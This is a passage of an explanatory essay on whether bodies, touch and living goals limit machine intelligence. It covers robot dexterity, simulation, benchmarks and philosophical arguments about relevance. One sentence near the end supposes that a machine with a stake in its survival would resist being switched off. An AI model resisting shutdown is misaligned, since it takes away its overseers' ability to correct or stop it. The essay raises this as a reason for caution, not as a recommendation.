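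Long plans are harder because every prediction starts from the previous one, so small errors build up. LeCun thinks much the same problem dooms language models. For world models, his remedy is to plan at several levels. Someone who wants to travel from an office in New York to Paris decides to get to the airport, then to take a taxi there, then to go down to the street, without planning every muscle movement in advance. The higher levels predict further ahead and in less detail. If this sort of remedy can limit the accumulation of errors in world models, something similar could presumably help language models.

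Some physical tasks may not need such a model. Cornelia Fermüller, another contributor to the workshop report, notes that animals often act directly on visual cues, such as how soon they will hit something, without building a complete three-dimensional model of their surroundings. She and her colleagues have shown that cues like these can be enough for jumping or passing through an opening.

V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video, about 62 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet no one would trust it with an everyday task such as preparing a child's breakfast. A shortage of visual data can't explain this. The learning method may be worse than a child's, or the data may lack something that a child gets.

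### What watching leaves out

A recording can't show viewers the results of their own actions. A child who wonders whether a cup will balance on its rim can find out in a second by trying it. A network trained on videos can learn only from what other people chose to do, and people mostly put cups down the right way up. A camera also can't record some quantities, such as the cup's weight or how hard a hand is squeezing it.

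Watching can also fail to show which of two things is the cause. Xie and Alanwar describe robot control programs, known as policies, that learned from examples in which either the written instruction or the layout of the scene was enough to identify the task. When the researchers changed the instruction but kept the layout, one policy never carried out the new instruction. The same design followed instructions on 97 per cent of trials in a scene where only the instruction identified the task. Training a single policy on both kinds of scene didn't help. That policy scored 98 per cent in one and 0 per cent in the other.

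More recordings of the same kind would not have solved this problem, because the instruction would have matched the layout in those too. But a learner that could try a different instruction and be rewarded for obeying it would soon learn that the words mattered. The size of the problem also depends on the training. A second kind of policy obeyed the changed instruction 28 per cent of the time, although it completed neither task in 42 per cent of cases.

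Ma and Narayanan cite systems that learned about gravity from images alone, but suspect that an embodied learner would have needed much less data and computing power. That would make learning without a body less efficient, but still possible with enough video and computers. Researchers are also looking for ways to reduce the data and computing power needed, such as inferring from a video what actions the people or machines in it must have taken.

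### Bodies made of software

An agent can also learn the consequences of its actions in a simulator, a program that calculates how objects move. Developers give the agent a simulated body with joints, motors and sensors. At first it moves mostly at random, and the program rewards it when it does something useful, such as staying upright. A training algorithm then makes the rewarded movements more likely, and the agent tries again. A simulated robot that falls downstairs doesn't need repairing. Developers can also run many copies at once. At normal speed, 4,000 copies would accumulate a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours of experience in four hours.

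Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that general intelligence requires a body, mainly because every generally accepted example of an intelligent agent has one. This is another inference from humans and animals alone, so it doesn't prove much. They too count simulated bodies as bodies, so even if the hypothesis is true, a machine could meet the requirement inside a data centre, provided the simulation is good enough.

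Simulation is often too inaccurate when objects touch. A program has to calculate movement in small steps. At 500 steps per second, a fingertip moving at one metre per second travels 2 millimetres per step, so it may already be 2 millimetres inside a cup when the program detects the contact. The program then has to push them apart with a force that no real cup would exert. Smaller steps reduce the error but take more computing time.

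Friction is difficult to simulate because it depends on details that the programmer may not know. A glass on a tilted tray starts to slide when the tangent of the angle exceeds the coefficient of friction, a measure of how well the two surfaces grip. If the simulator uses a coefficient of 0.5, the glass stays put up to about 26.6 degrees. If the real tray is a little damp and the coefficient is 0.4, the glass slides at 21.8 degrees, and a robot waiter that learned in simulation to tilt the tray to 25 degrees will drop it. Soft objects are even harder to simulate. A towel can bend almost anywhere and in almost any direction, but simulators usually represent it as a limited number of connected points, which leaves out many of its folds.

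Developers can make the agent more robust by randomly varying friction, weight and lighting during training, so that it learns movements that work across the range. This helps if the real world falls within that range, but it can also make the agent overcautious. Even synthetic images can cause problems. Yianni Karabatis, a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, writes in the workshop report that vision models trained on them failed to generalise to different kinds of data.

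These faults matter much less for an agent navigating a building than for one folding laundry. A simulator also contains only the physics its programmers already know, so an agent can learn familiar facts in it, such as how cups behave, but will not discover a new property of glue.

### How fast the gap is closing

V-JEPA 2 correctly named 77.3 per cent of the actions in Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of people doing simple things with objects. That is a good result, but recognising that someone is pushing a box is easier than predicting when the box will tip over. LeCun also says that AMI's video models can detect impossible events on screen. A test could compare a model's prediction error on two clips, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one, such as a ball vanishing behind a screen. The error should rise sharply at the impossible event, much as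 babies look longer at one. LeCun's company has a commercial interest in the claim, so independent tests would be stronger evidence than his statement.

Another test measures whether models rely on the images they are given. When two sources of information disagree, the best estimate weights each one by its reliability, which is the inverse square of its typical error. Suppose a picture suggests that there are 10 apples, with a typical error of 1, and a caption gives 12, with a typical error of 2. The picture should get four times as much weight as the caption, so the best estimate is 10.4. The human brain roughly follows this rule. Xie and Alanwar tested six models that take both images and text, and found that the models adjusted the weights in the right direction as reliability changed, but only by 11 to 82 per cent of the ideal amount. Many of their answers copied the text. So adding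 images to a language model doesn't guarantee that it will use them well, although the differences between the models suggest that better training could bring them much closer to the ideal.

The fastest progress has come on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, so the test measures learning through action without requiring a physical body. Humans can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5 per cent. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the Foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on its Standard harness, the software that connects every model to the games in the same way. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on another harness, which had features OpenAI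 designed to manage the model's memory of what had happened.

This is strong evidence that an agent can learn from the consequences of its actions without a body. But nothing in these games is slippery or soft, and the player always has an exact record of its moves, so we can't infer much from the rate of improvement about how quickly machines will learn to handle wet trays.

LeCun's own examples give a rough idea of how fast machines are learning about the physical world. In March 2024 he complained that no machine could load a dishwasher like a ten-year-old or learn to drive in 20 hours like a teenager. Two years later he was still making both complaints, though he had dropped one about mathematics. Driving is the better test of physical understanding because a computer can operate a car's controls directly, while loading a dishwasher is partly a test of hands. Driverless taxis already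 carry passengers in some cities, but they needed far more than 20 hours of practice, and LeCun's standard is a car that can drive anywhere. Machines are acquiring this kind of knowledge, but so far it has taken them years to make the sort of progress they made on games in a few months.

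## Handling objects: touch, dexterity and the state of robots

Loading a dishwasher takes dexterity as well as knowledge about dishes. A person doing it holds a wet glass tightly enough not to drop it and loosely enough not to break it, and can feel when it has caught on the rack. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argued that humanoid robots will not learn this kind of skill from the data companies are collecting for them, however many billions the companies spend.

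Roboticists have been working on the problem for more than sixty years. In 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, got a computer-controlled arm to pick up and stack blocks. The parallel-jaw gripper, which has two fingers that slide together and apart, appeared a few years later and is still the most common robot hand. Engineers have since built many hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks writes that none has been strong and durable enough for industrial work. Brooks has a financial interest in the question, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money, though the people he criticises have far more at stake.

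### Why touch might be different

Figure and Tesla, two of the companies building humanoids, hope to repeat what worked for language by collecting an enormous number of examples and training a neural network on them. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick things up. Brooks expects this to fail, for roughly the following reasons:

1. Learning from large amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and text generation.
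2. It worked in those fields because engineers already knew how to capture the signal and prepare it for a learning program.
3. Nobody has a comparable way to capture, store or replay touch.
4. Human dexterity relies heavily on touch.
5. Therefore, training on videos and recorded movements will not produce human dexterity.

Speech recognition is a good example of what he means by preparing a signal. A computer measures the sound perhaps 16,000 times per second, boosts the high frequencies that help distinguish consonants, cuts the signal into overlapping pieces of about 25 milliseconds, and calculates how much of the sound in each piece falls in each frequency band. The neural network receives the result instead of the raw sound. Engineers inherited much of this from the telephone industry, which had worked out how much of a voice it could discard before listeners stopped understanding it.

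Images and text had similar help. Software arranges a camera's stream of numbers in a grid, so that neighbouring points stay together, and the networks Brooks describes can detect the same patterns at any position. Their design comes from research on the brains of cats and monkeys. Text was easier still, because people had already invented writing to send language to readers in other places and times.

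No device captures touch the way a microphone captures sound or a camera captures images. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 low-threshold mechanoreceptors, sensors that respond to gentle pressure. Each fingertip has about 1,000 of them. They come in four types, and some detect the faint vibrations of an object that is starting to slip. Muscles and tendons have further sensors for stretch and force.

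To show how much touch matters, Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numb from an anaesthetic. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match and fumbles with the one she finally gets hold of. She still lights it, but takes four times as long.

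The companies' videos contain almost nothing of what her fingertips normally sense. Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely while a computer records its movements, isn't much better, because the computer mostly stores motor positions. A gripper closed on a steel bolt is in almost the same position whether it is barely touching the bolt or squeezing with all its strength.

Three successes are not many to generalise from. Despite his physical grounding hypothesis, Brooks now admits that language models became proficient at language, and at answering general questions, with no direct experience of anything except language, which he says was "head spinning" for him and most other researchers. If he was wrong about what data a machine needs to write fluently, he may also be wrong about what it needs to handle objects well. One of his readers made this objection in the comments,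 but added that the internet contained enough text to train a language model, whereas nobody has a comparable collection of data on dexterity.

Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and would not be enough for factory work or nursing. His example was reaching into a bag, recognising objects he can't see and pulling out the right one. His reply seems fair. Her case, like those of people born without arms or sight, shows that a person can do a lot despite what they lack, but it doesn't show that a robot without touch could do every manual job.

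Even if all of Brooks's premises are true, his conclusion applies only to robots that learn without touch. He doesn't claim that engineers could never record touch, and he praises Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT for trying. In their system, a person wears a glove rigidly attached to a robot hand about 10 centimetres from their own. The robot's fingers copy the person's, and sensors in its fingers and palm record what they touch while the person feels some of the force through the joints. Brooks considers this a long way from human touch, but a step beyond collecting only images.

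He also suspects that most projects are trying to learn the wrong thing. They train a policy that maps current sensor readings directly to an immediate action. People often seem to follow a plan, such as finding the edge of the lid and then twisting it, and use touch to adjust it as they go. A robot might therefore have to learn both the plan and the adjustments.

Brooks thinks it is "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do people's manual work as well and more cheaply within decades. He expects the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. In fifteen years, he predicts, there will be plenty of robots that people call humanoids, but many will have wheels, one to three arms, and two-fingered grippers or suction cups. Much of this forecast is about the machines' shape, which hardly matters for superintelligence, since specialised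 robots on wheels could together do a great deal of physical work.

### How a robot turns an instruction into movement

The main alternative to Brooks's pessimism is the vision-language-action model. Yann Rivière and Jean-Stanislas Denain reviewed the state of robotics for the research institute Epoch AI. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks uses a network with broad training, and several of these networks are vision-language-action models. When a robot uses one, roughly the following happens:

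1. The robot's cameras take pictures. Software cuts each picture into small patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers. It also turns the instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", into tokens.
2. A large neural network combines the patches and the tokens. It is usually a transformer, the same design that language models use.
3. Another part of the network, often called the action expert, turns the result into a short series of movements. These might be the positions that each joint and the gripper should reach over the next second.
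4. The motors carry out some or all of the series, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle starts again.

A vision-language-action model can go straight from the pictures to the movement a person would probably have made, whereas LeCun's world models first have to compare the predicted results of different actions.

Developers usually start with a network that has already learned from text and images on the web, which gives it some information about objects, such as what a teapot is and that people fill it with water. They then train the network on recordings of many robots doing many tasks, mostly under teleoperation. For each moment in a recording, a training program compares the movement the network proposes with the one the person made, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Finally, developers fine-tune the network on recordings of the task they want the robot to do.

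If a computer stores the pictures and movements 50 times per second, a 20-second demonstration provides 1,000 examples to learn from. Repeating the demonstration 200 times provides 200,000 examples in a little over an hour of recording. But all of them may show the same towel on the same table, so some developers add reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives an idea of what each stage of training contributes. The company fine-tuned π0.6, one of its own robot models, on a set of household tasks. The model succeeded 52 per cent of the time on average and got 72 per cent of the way through the tasks. The researchers also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model, trained on text and images but not on data from robots. It never succeeded and got only 9 per cent of the way. This supports the idea that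 dexterity is hard to learn from descriptions or pictures, and suggests that practice at other physical tasks helps a lot, though here that practice came from robots that already exist.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the warehouse robotics company Ambi Robotics, has estimated how much training data robots lack. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year's worth.

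LeCun's figure of 30 trillion tokens allows a rough check of Goldberg's number. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 22.5 trillion words, which would take about 171,000 years to read at 250 words per minute without stopping. Goldberg's number is therefore the right order of magnitude for the text. It is much less reliable as an estimate of what robots need, because it rests on the assumption that they need as many hours of data as language models do.

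He remarks that at the current rate of collection, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. But the rate depends on how many robots are collecting. If a year means 8,760 hours, 100,000 years is 876 million hours. A robot that runs for 16 hours a day produces 5,840 hours a year, so *N* robots would need 150,000/*N* years. That is 150 years for 1,000 robots and 1.5 years for 100,000.

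By this arithmetic, companies could close the gap by building more robots, but somebody would have to control them. Teleoperating 100,000 robots for 16 hours a day would take 200,000 eight-hour shifts every day. Robots that work on their own wouldn't need operators, but they can't produce much useful data on tasks they are unable to do.

Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs that robots can already do well enough to earn money. Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages. Data from working robots improves their performance and helps them learn related jobs, such as stacking packages, which produce more data. The machines also use conventional engineering, such as explicit calculations of how an arm should move, to make up for what the neural networks haven't learned yet.

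The calculation also treats every hour as equally valuable. Ambi's 22 years consist entirely of package sorting, and the hundredth year of sorting packages presumably teaches a robot less than the first. Rivière and Denain note that Amazon has deployed over a million robotic units, but most have limited autonomy, and moving goods around a warehouse teaches a machine nothing about handling buttons. If Brooks is right, 100,000 years of recordings without touch might still lack the most important information.

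The target of 100,000 years of data could also be too high. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, which is less than two years of data by Goldberg's measure, and can handle more kinds of things than any robot. A better learning method might therefore need far less data.

Other sources could supply some of the data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube contains about 35,000 years of video, but he thinks recovering precise finger movements from flat images will remain extremely difficult. He also considers simulation too unreliable for handling objects. Physical Intelligence is more hopeful about video. A list of its research describes a study of how robots become able to learn from videos of people as their models grow.

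Goldberg still expects learning from data to eventually produce general-purpose robots and surpass the engineering he recommends. He disagrees with the enthusiasts about when this will happen.

### Running is easier than hammering

Legged robots have improved a great deal. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, 0.94 seconds faster than Usain Bolt's record (Live Science, *Faster than Usain Bolt*, 2026). It also beat the human record for 400 metres by almost five seconds. In April, another robot had finished a half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than any human has run one (AP, *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record*, 2026).

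But the humanoids at the games struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails, as Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress* (2026) reports. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* adds that the two robots that beat Bolt's time on the opening day then crashed into a padded wall. Jonathan Roberts, a professor of robotics at Queensland University of Technology, thinks humanoids are still a very long way from helping with daily tasks at home.

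Current methods work much better for running than for hammering. Simulators are accurate enough to teach a robot to run, because its feet land on similar ground at each step and small errors rarely matter. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Sprint records are therefore evidence that robots' motors and balance have improved, but almost no evidence that their hands have.

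### What companies have shown

Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, was disappointed by the previous year's games because he thought people wanted robots that could do chores. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* he set fifteen challenges involving doors, laundry, tools, fingertip manipulation and wet objects. They ranged from wiping a counter to hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out. The robot had to work on its own, in an uncut video at normal speed, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson did.

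Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the test's 15 challenges within months, including spreading peanut butter, washing a greasy pan and unlocking a door. The test's creator had expected the hardest challenges to take a year or more. The company needed under nine hours of data for most of the ones it completed.

The robots had no force sensors. Holson had believed that a robot would need to feel force to turn a key or spread peanut butter, and he told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras could do. A camera on the robot's wrist records its rubber fingers bending as they grip something, or the bread sinking under the knife, and the network can use this to estimate roughly how hard the robot is pressing. This weakens Brooks's argument for any task where the camera has a clear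 view, but not for tasks where it doesn't, such as finding keys at the bottom of a bag.

These results are impressive, but the company tested its own robots. Holson chose the tasks, so the results are better evidence than a demonstration the company designed itself. Still, a robot that succeeds 52 per cent of the time on average is not much use in a kitchen. The company had also trained it on each task, so the tests don't show how well it would do on an unfamiliar one.

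Two of the failures had mundane causes. Physical Intelligence did not try the dress shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, and its robot could peel an orange only with a tool, which broke the rules. The robot picked up its key from a table, but Holson had wanted it to take keys dropped into its hand and turn the right one around without putting them down. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II* lists this version as unclaimed. Holson's new challenges include catching an egg, opening a granola bar, putting on a duvet cover and hammering in a nail, and his page showed no winners in late August 2026.

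Some companies have also reported results over hours or months. Rivière and Denain describe a robot from DYNA Robotics that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a success rate of 99.4 per cent. DYNA's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, and 99 per cent were good enough. A humanoid from Figure sorted packages for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95 per cent, but at about a quarter of a person's speed.

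Clothes vary more than napkins and towels do, and Physical Intelligence reports 95 per cent success on T-shirts and shorts but 75 per cent on harder items such as jeans. Figure has come closest to passing LeCun's dishwasher test. Its robot loads and unloads glasses, bowls and plates, adds detergent and starts the machine. It doesn't handle forks or knives, though, and Figure hasn't shown it working in an unfamiliar kitchen.

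### What outsiders have measured

Rivière and Denain rated robots on eleven tasks that involve handling things. The review is independent, but much of its evidence comes from companies' videos and statements. These were the ratings in February 2026:

| State of the art | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking and placing warehouse items |
| Works fairly well in the laboratory | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
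| Works with serious limits | Connecting cables inside a computer, inserting small objects, cleaning a kitchen, watering plants, taking out the rubbish |
| Only fragments of the task shown | Assembling flat-pack furniture, cooking simple meals |

Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots in warehouses succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle outside such controlled places is transfer, meaning the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Speed matters less because, although robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, they can work 20 hours a day, and few people would mind a slow robot folding laundry while they were out.

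Tests by other researchers support the point about transfer. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports results for π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, on simulated tasks. Among the tasks it had trained on, the model took meat off a grill every time and closed a jar 87 per cent of the time, but never put a square peg in place. It succeeded 24 per cent of the time on average at tasks it had not trained on. That is far too low for a household robot, but a machine that could only replay its training would score close to zero.

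Developers get better results when they test their own models. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) presents a model that succeeded 92.5 per cent of the time on short, familiar tasks with one arm and 72 per cent on tasks that needed two. On longer tasks with unfamiliar objects it scored 82.5 per cent, though this score gives credit for each completed step. *LM-X* (2026) reports an average of 85 per cent on three tasks with one kind of robot, compared with 33 per cent for an older model. However, every model in the comparison had first trained on those tasks.

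Most of these experiments are small. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) gave each model five attempts per task on a real robot. One model folded a towel five times out of five in familiar conditions and four times in unfamiliar ones. It stacked blocks twice in familiar conditions and never in unfamiliar ones. Two successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 5 to 85 per cent, so the drop in block stacking could easily be chance.

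*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) criticises the field for testing robots on 25 or fewer attempts, almost always without stating the uncertainty. A robot that succeeds in 20 of 25 attempts may have a true success rate anywhere from 59 to 93 per cent. Showing that a robot is at least 99 per cent reliable takes about 300 attempts in a row without a failure, and hardly any laboratory runs that many.

Sergey Arkhangelskiy's own benchmark, PhAIL, is closer to a day's work. A robot arm moves items from one container to another, and the operators measure how many it moves per hour and how long it runs before someone has to help. According to the launch announcement, they ran each of four models hundreds of times without knowing which one was in control. In Smith's summary of the results, which its publisher labels as AI-generated, the best model worked at 5 per cent of human speed and needed help every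 four minutes. If those figures are correct, general models are much worse at picking than the purpose-built systems that warehouses already use.

### How fast robots are improving

None of these failures looks like a hard limit. A gripper that is too wide for a sleeve needs a redesign. Holson told Scientific American that touch sensors are worse, more expensive and more delicate than cameras, but he also pointed out that engineers have been working on cameras for a long time. If robots need a much better sense of touch, developing one could take years. That need would be a barrier only if no artificial sensor could ever meet it, and nobody cited here argues that.

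Robots are learning individual skills quickly. Holson meant his challenges to forecast what would come next, and he was wrong by more than a year. He used to think that home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. His estimate is still much more cautious than that of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. Scientific American reports that Huang called humanoids a "few-years-away problem" in March 2025.

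Progress towards reliability is slower. Holson compares it to Waymo, which had driverless cars on the road in 2009 but didn't sell him a ride until 2024. He expects many of the robots that do well in videos to fail when the table, the lighting or the sock is different, and he estimates that each step towards coping with such changes takes about ten times as much data. At that rate, a task that now needs nine hours of recordings would need 90 hours after one step and 900 after two. A company could collect that much data for one task but not for every task in a house, unless learning some tasks continues to reduce the data needed for others.

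Brooks's own forecast may have been too pessimistic. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims that they match human speed with 99 per cent reliability. Rivière and Denain consider this notable because the connectors are on flexible cables, which twist and sag. If the claim is true and the robots save money, humanoids with some dexterity became profitable far sooner than Brooks predicted. But the figures come from CATL itself, and a robot that does one job on one production line is far from able to replace human workers across all tasks.

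Factories are easier for robots than homes are, because engineers can arrange the work to suit the robots. To get more computers, a superintelligence would need factory robots more than household ones. Construction and repair may well take longest to automate, because much of that work happens in cramped or changing places that nobody has arranged to suit robots.

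## Goals and relevance: whether only a living body can supply them

A robot that could wire a house without help would meet most of the demands critics make about bodies. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think it would still lack the most important thing, because it would have nothing at stake. An animal has to keep itself alive, so food, warmth and danger matter to it. If a robot wires a house badly, that is a problem for its owner, not the robot. On this view, only a living thing can act for itself or tell what is relevant in a situation, so an ordinary robot can no more do these things than a chatbot can.

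This version of the objection could be a barrier in principle, because better cameras and hands would not answer it. Nor would Chalmers's reply to Heylighen that a rich environment would be enough to give an AI values.

### The robot, the battery and the bomb

The worry about relevance comes from the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Suppose a program stores 100 facts about a house and can perform 20 actions. Opening a window changes the temperature of a room but not the colour of the door. A program that reasons by strict logic can't infer that the colour stays the same unless the programmer has stated which facts each action leaves unchanged. That could take nearly 2,000 statements for one house. Logicians later found compact ways to specify that things stay the same unless something changes them. This left the broader problem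 of how a thinker knows which of an action's countless possible consequences deserve attention.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the difficulty of judging what is relevant in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too, and it destroys the robot. The robot knew where the bomb was but hadn't worked out that moving the wagon would bring the bomb along. The designers then build a robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, instructed to ignore irrelevant consequences, sits outside the room ruling out thousands of them one by one until the bomb goes off.

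Brooks's robots avoided much of this trouble by sensing the world instead of reasoning from a stored description. In *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009), the cognitive scientists Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke accept that this was progress but argue that the problem returns in another form, because a robot still needs a point of view from which some of what it senses matters and the rest does not.

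### Staying alive as a source of goals

Living bodies regulate themselves by homeostasis, keeping internal conditions within the limits survival requires. A person who gets too cold shivers and looks for a coat. A thermostat also keeps a temperature steady, but Froese and Ziemke don't believe anything matters to it.

Their account of the difference comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who compared an organism with a torpedo that steers towards its target. Unlike the torpedo, which exists whether or not its steering works, an organism exists only as long as it keeps maintaining itself. In a living cell, for example, chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals together. If the reactions stop for good, the cell dies. A robot with a flat battery is still the same robot and will work again when someone recharges it.

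Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system acts for itself only if its goals are its own, and not just goals that a designer gave it or an observer sees in it.
2. Its goals are its own only if it continually produces and maintains itself under conditions that threaten to destroy it.
3. Its surroundings mean something to it only if it can also adapt its behaviour to protect its existence.
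4. Today's robots do not produce and maintain themselves in this way.
5. Therefore, today's robots have no goals of their own, and their surroundings mean nothing to them.

Froese and Ziemke don't think a programmer can fix this by adding drives. They discuss a robot with inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but in their view it wants a drink only in a metaphorical sense. Searle had a similar reason for thinking a robot body would not give a program understanding.

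Even living cells may not be enough to give a machine understanding. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, a chapter arguing against the singularity, the computer scientist Mark Bishop denies that putting an AI into a "conventional tin can robot" gives it the right sort of body. He and Slawomir Nasuto had also considered robots controlled by cultures of real neurons, and concluded that these understand nothing either, because the experimenter connects the neurons to the sensors and motors in a way unrelated to what the cells need to stay alive.

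Froese and Ziemke want to explain natural minds, and they say the shortcomings they describe might not matter to an engineer. They also admit that the link between self-maintenance and a meaningful point of view is not a matter of strict logic, and ask readers to judge it by how well it fits the rest of the theory. That is a reasonable way to defend a theory of life but a weak basis for saying what machines can never do. *Living systems* disputes the link itself, arguing that the way organisms interact with their surroundings doesn't justify the language of purposes that theorists like Froese and Ziemke use. It contrasts these theorists with supporters of an older theory of self-producing systems, who start from the same observation and draw different conclusions.

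### Building a machine that could come to harm

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio see the lack of anything at stake as something engineers could put right. They set out their proposal in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), and the reasoning is roughly this:

1. In an unpredictable world, an intelligent agent should have its own overriding goal of preserving itself, as organisms do.
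2. Organisms preserve themselves through homeostasis, and in some of them feelings indicate how well this is going.
3. A machine with a vulnerable body and sensors to monitor its condition could regulate itself in a similar way.
4. Such a machine might therefore acquire something like feelings, which would motivate it and help it to evaluate its own behaviour.

Man and Damasio suggest building machines from soft materials, which can carry sensors throughout and register a tear or a squeeze. They expect such machines to work better across a range of environments. They proposed this but did not test it. If they are right, the lack of a living body would at most delay superintelligence.

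A robot with a delicate skin probably wouldn't satisfy Froese and Ziemke, because it still doesn't produce itself. They consider it impractical, and perhaps impossible, to build artificial agents with a full metabolism. But they leave open whether metabolism is the only way to meet their condition. They also use a broader definition, under which a system is autonomous if its processes depend on one another and keep regenerating the whole. A self-sufficient AI, in Cotra's sense, would come close to this, because its network of machines would fall apart if it stopped working. The network might satisfy the condition even if no single robot in it did.

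Engineers also have reasons not to build machines with a stake in their own survival. A robot is more convenient if it can survive a flat battery, and a machine with such a stake would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

### The argument that relevance is not computable

If the machine still ran on algorithms, a delicate body would not satisfy Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. They say that organisms live in a "large world", where any number of things might turn out to matter and the clues are few and often misleading. An algorithm operates in a "small world", where programmers have already settled, directly or indirectly, what can count as a problem or a solution. They argue along these lines:

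1. Before an agent can solve a problem by following rules, it has to pick out the features of the situation that are relevant.
2. In a large world, nobody can list all the possibly relevant features in advance, and they have no property in common that a rule could use to find them.
3. An algorithm that searched for the relevant features would first have to work out where to search, which is another problem of relevance, and so on without end.
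4. Therefore, no algorithm can completely capture how an agent finds what is relevant.
5. Organisms find what is relevant all the time.
6. Therefore, thinking is not fundamentally computation, and purely algorithmic systems that think and act like humans are "a pipe dream".

Jaeger and colleagues argue that a system which cannot die or suffer damage has no reason to act. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) claims that the architecture of current AI is too "flat" for real agency, however large the models become. The parts of a cell make and maintain one another, whereas a language model does nothing to make the chip it runs on.

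The endless regress in the third step would also arise for a living thing if it had to choose how to choose before choosing what to attend to. Jaeger and colleagues' own example shows how to avoid this. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison because generations of trial and error left it with that habit. Jaeger and colleagues count this as a basic way of finding what is relevant, even though the bacterium has no intentions or awareness.

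But trial and error can give a neural network habits as well. Training adjusts the network to give some features of a situation more weight than others, so it does not list every feature and rule most of them out, as Dennett's third robot does. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that people set the target for the training, while an organism's goals come from the organism. That difference is real, but a network may still be very good at picking out what matters to a goal that people gave it.

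The fourth step depends on the word "completely". Jaeger and colleagues compare their argument with Gödel's theorem that any consistent and sufficiently powerful system of rules for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. They accept that an algorithm might mimic the process of finding what is relevant, and claim only that it would miss something. But people also miss things, so a machine would only have to miss less than they do to surpass them, and the argument sets no limit on how good the mimicry could become.

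### Goals that somebody else assigns

Jaeger and colleagues say that a feature's relevance depends on the agent's goals and on whether the feature helps or hinders them. By that definition, the bomb is relevant to Dennett's robot once the robot has the goal of rescuing its battery, even if it doesn't care about the bomb or the battery. Similarly, an accountant with no interest in a client's business can still find the mistake in its books.

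The need to stay alive also explains less about human thinking than this view requires. It doesn't explain, for example, how a mathematician knows which approach to a proof is worth trying. Hunger strikers put a cause above their own survival without losing the ability to reason. These abilities may well have evolved from simpler ones that kept animals alive, as a defender of the view could argue, but that doesn't show that a machine has to acquire them in the same way.

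Bishop argues that any apparent goal in a robot at best reflects its designer's wishes, and asks why a robot would set out to subjugate humanity unless an engineer had programmed it to. His question is about motive, but a machine doesn't need motives of its own to be capable. Jonas's torpedo has none and can still sink a ship. A machine could likewise design better chips because somebody asked it to.

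Fellous and colleagues put the contrast differently. They suggest that embodiment may be the key to moving from "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already show, to "actual" general intelligence, but they don't say how to tell the two apart. A simulated storm clearly differs from a real one, since it makes nobody wet. But if a program simulating a mathematician produces a valid proof, the proof is as good as any other. Intelligence seems more like the proof than the storm, at least if we judge it by results.

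Their suggestion also gives little support to the view that only living things can have goals. Since they count simulated bodies as bodies, an AI might become "actually" intelligent without a living or even a physical body. They propose mechanisms for sensing pain and pleasure as a basis for artificial emotions, which is closer to Man and Damasio's plan than to a claim that machines can't have goals.

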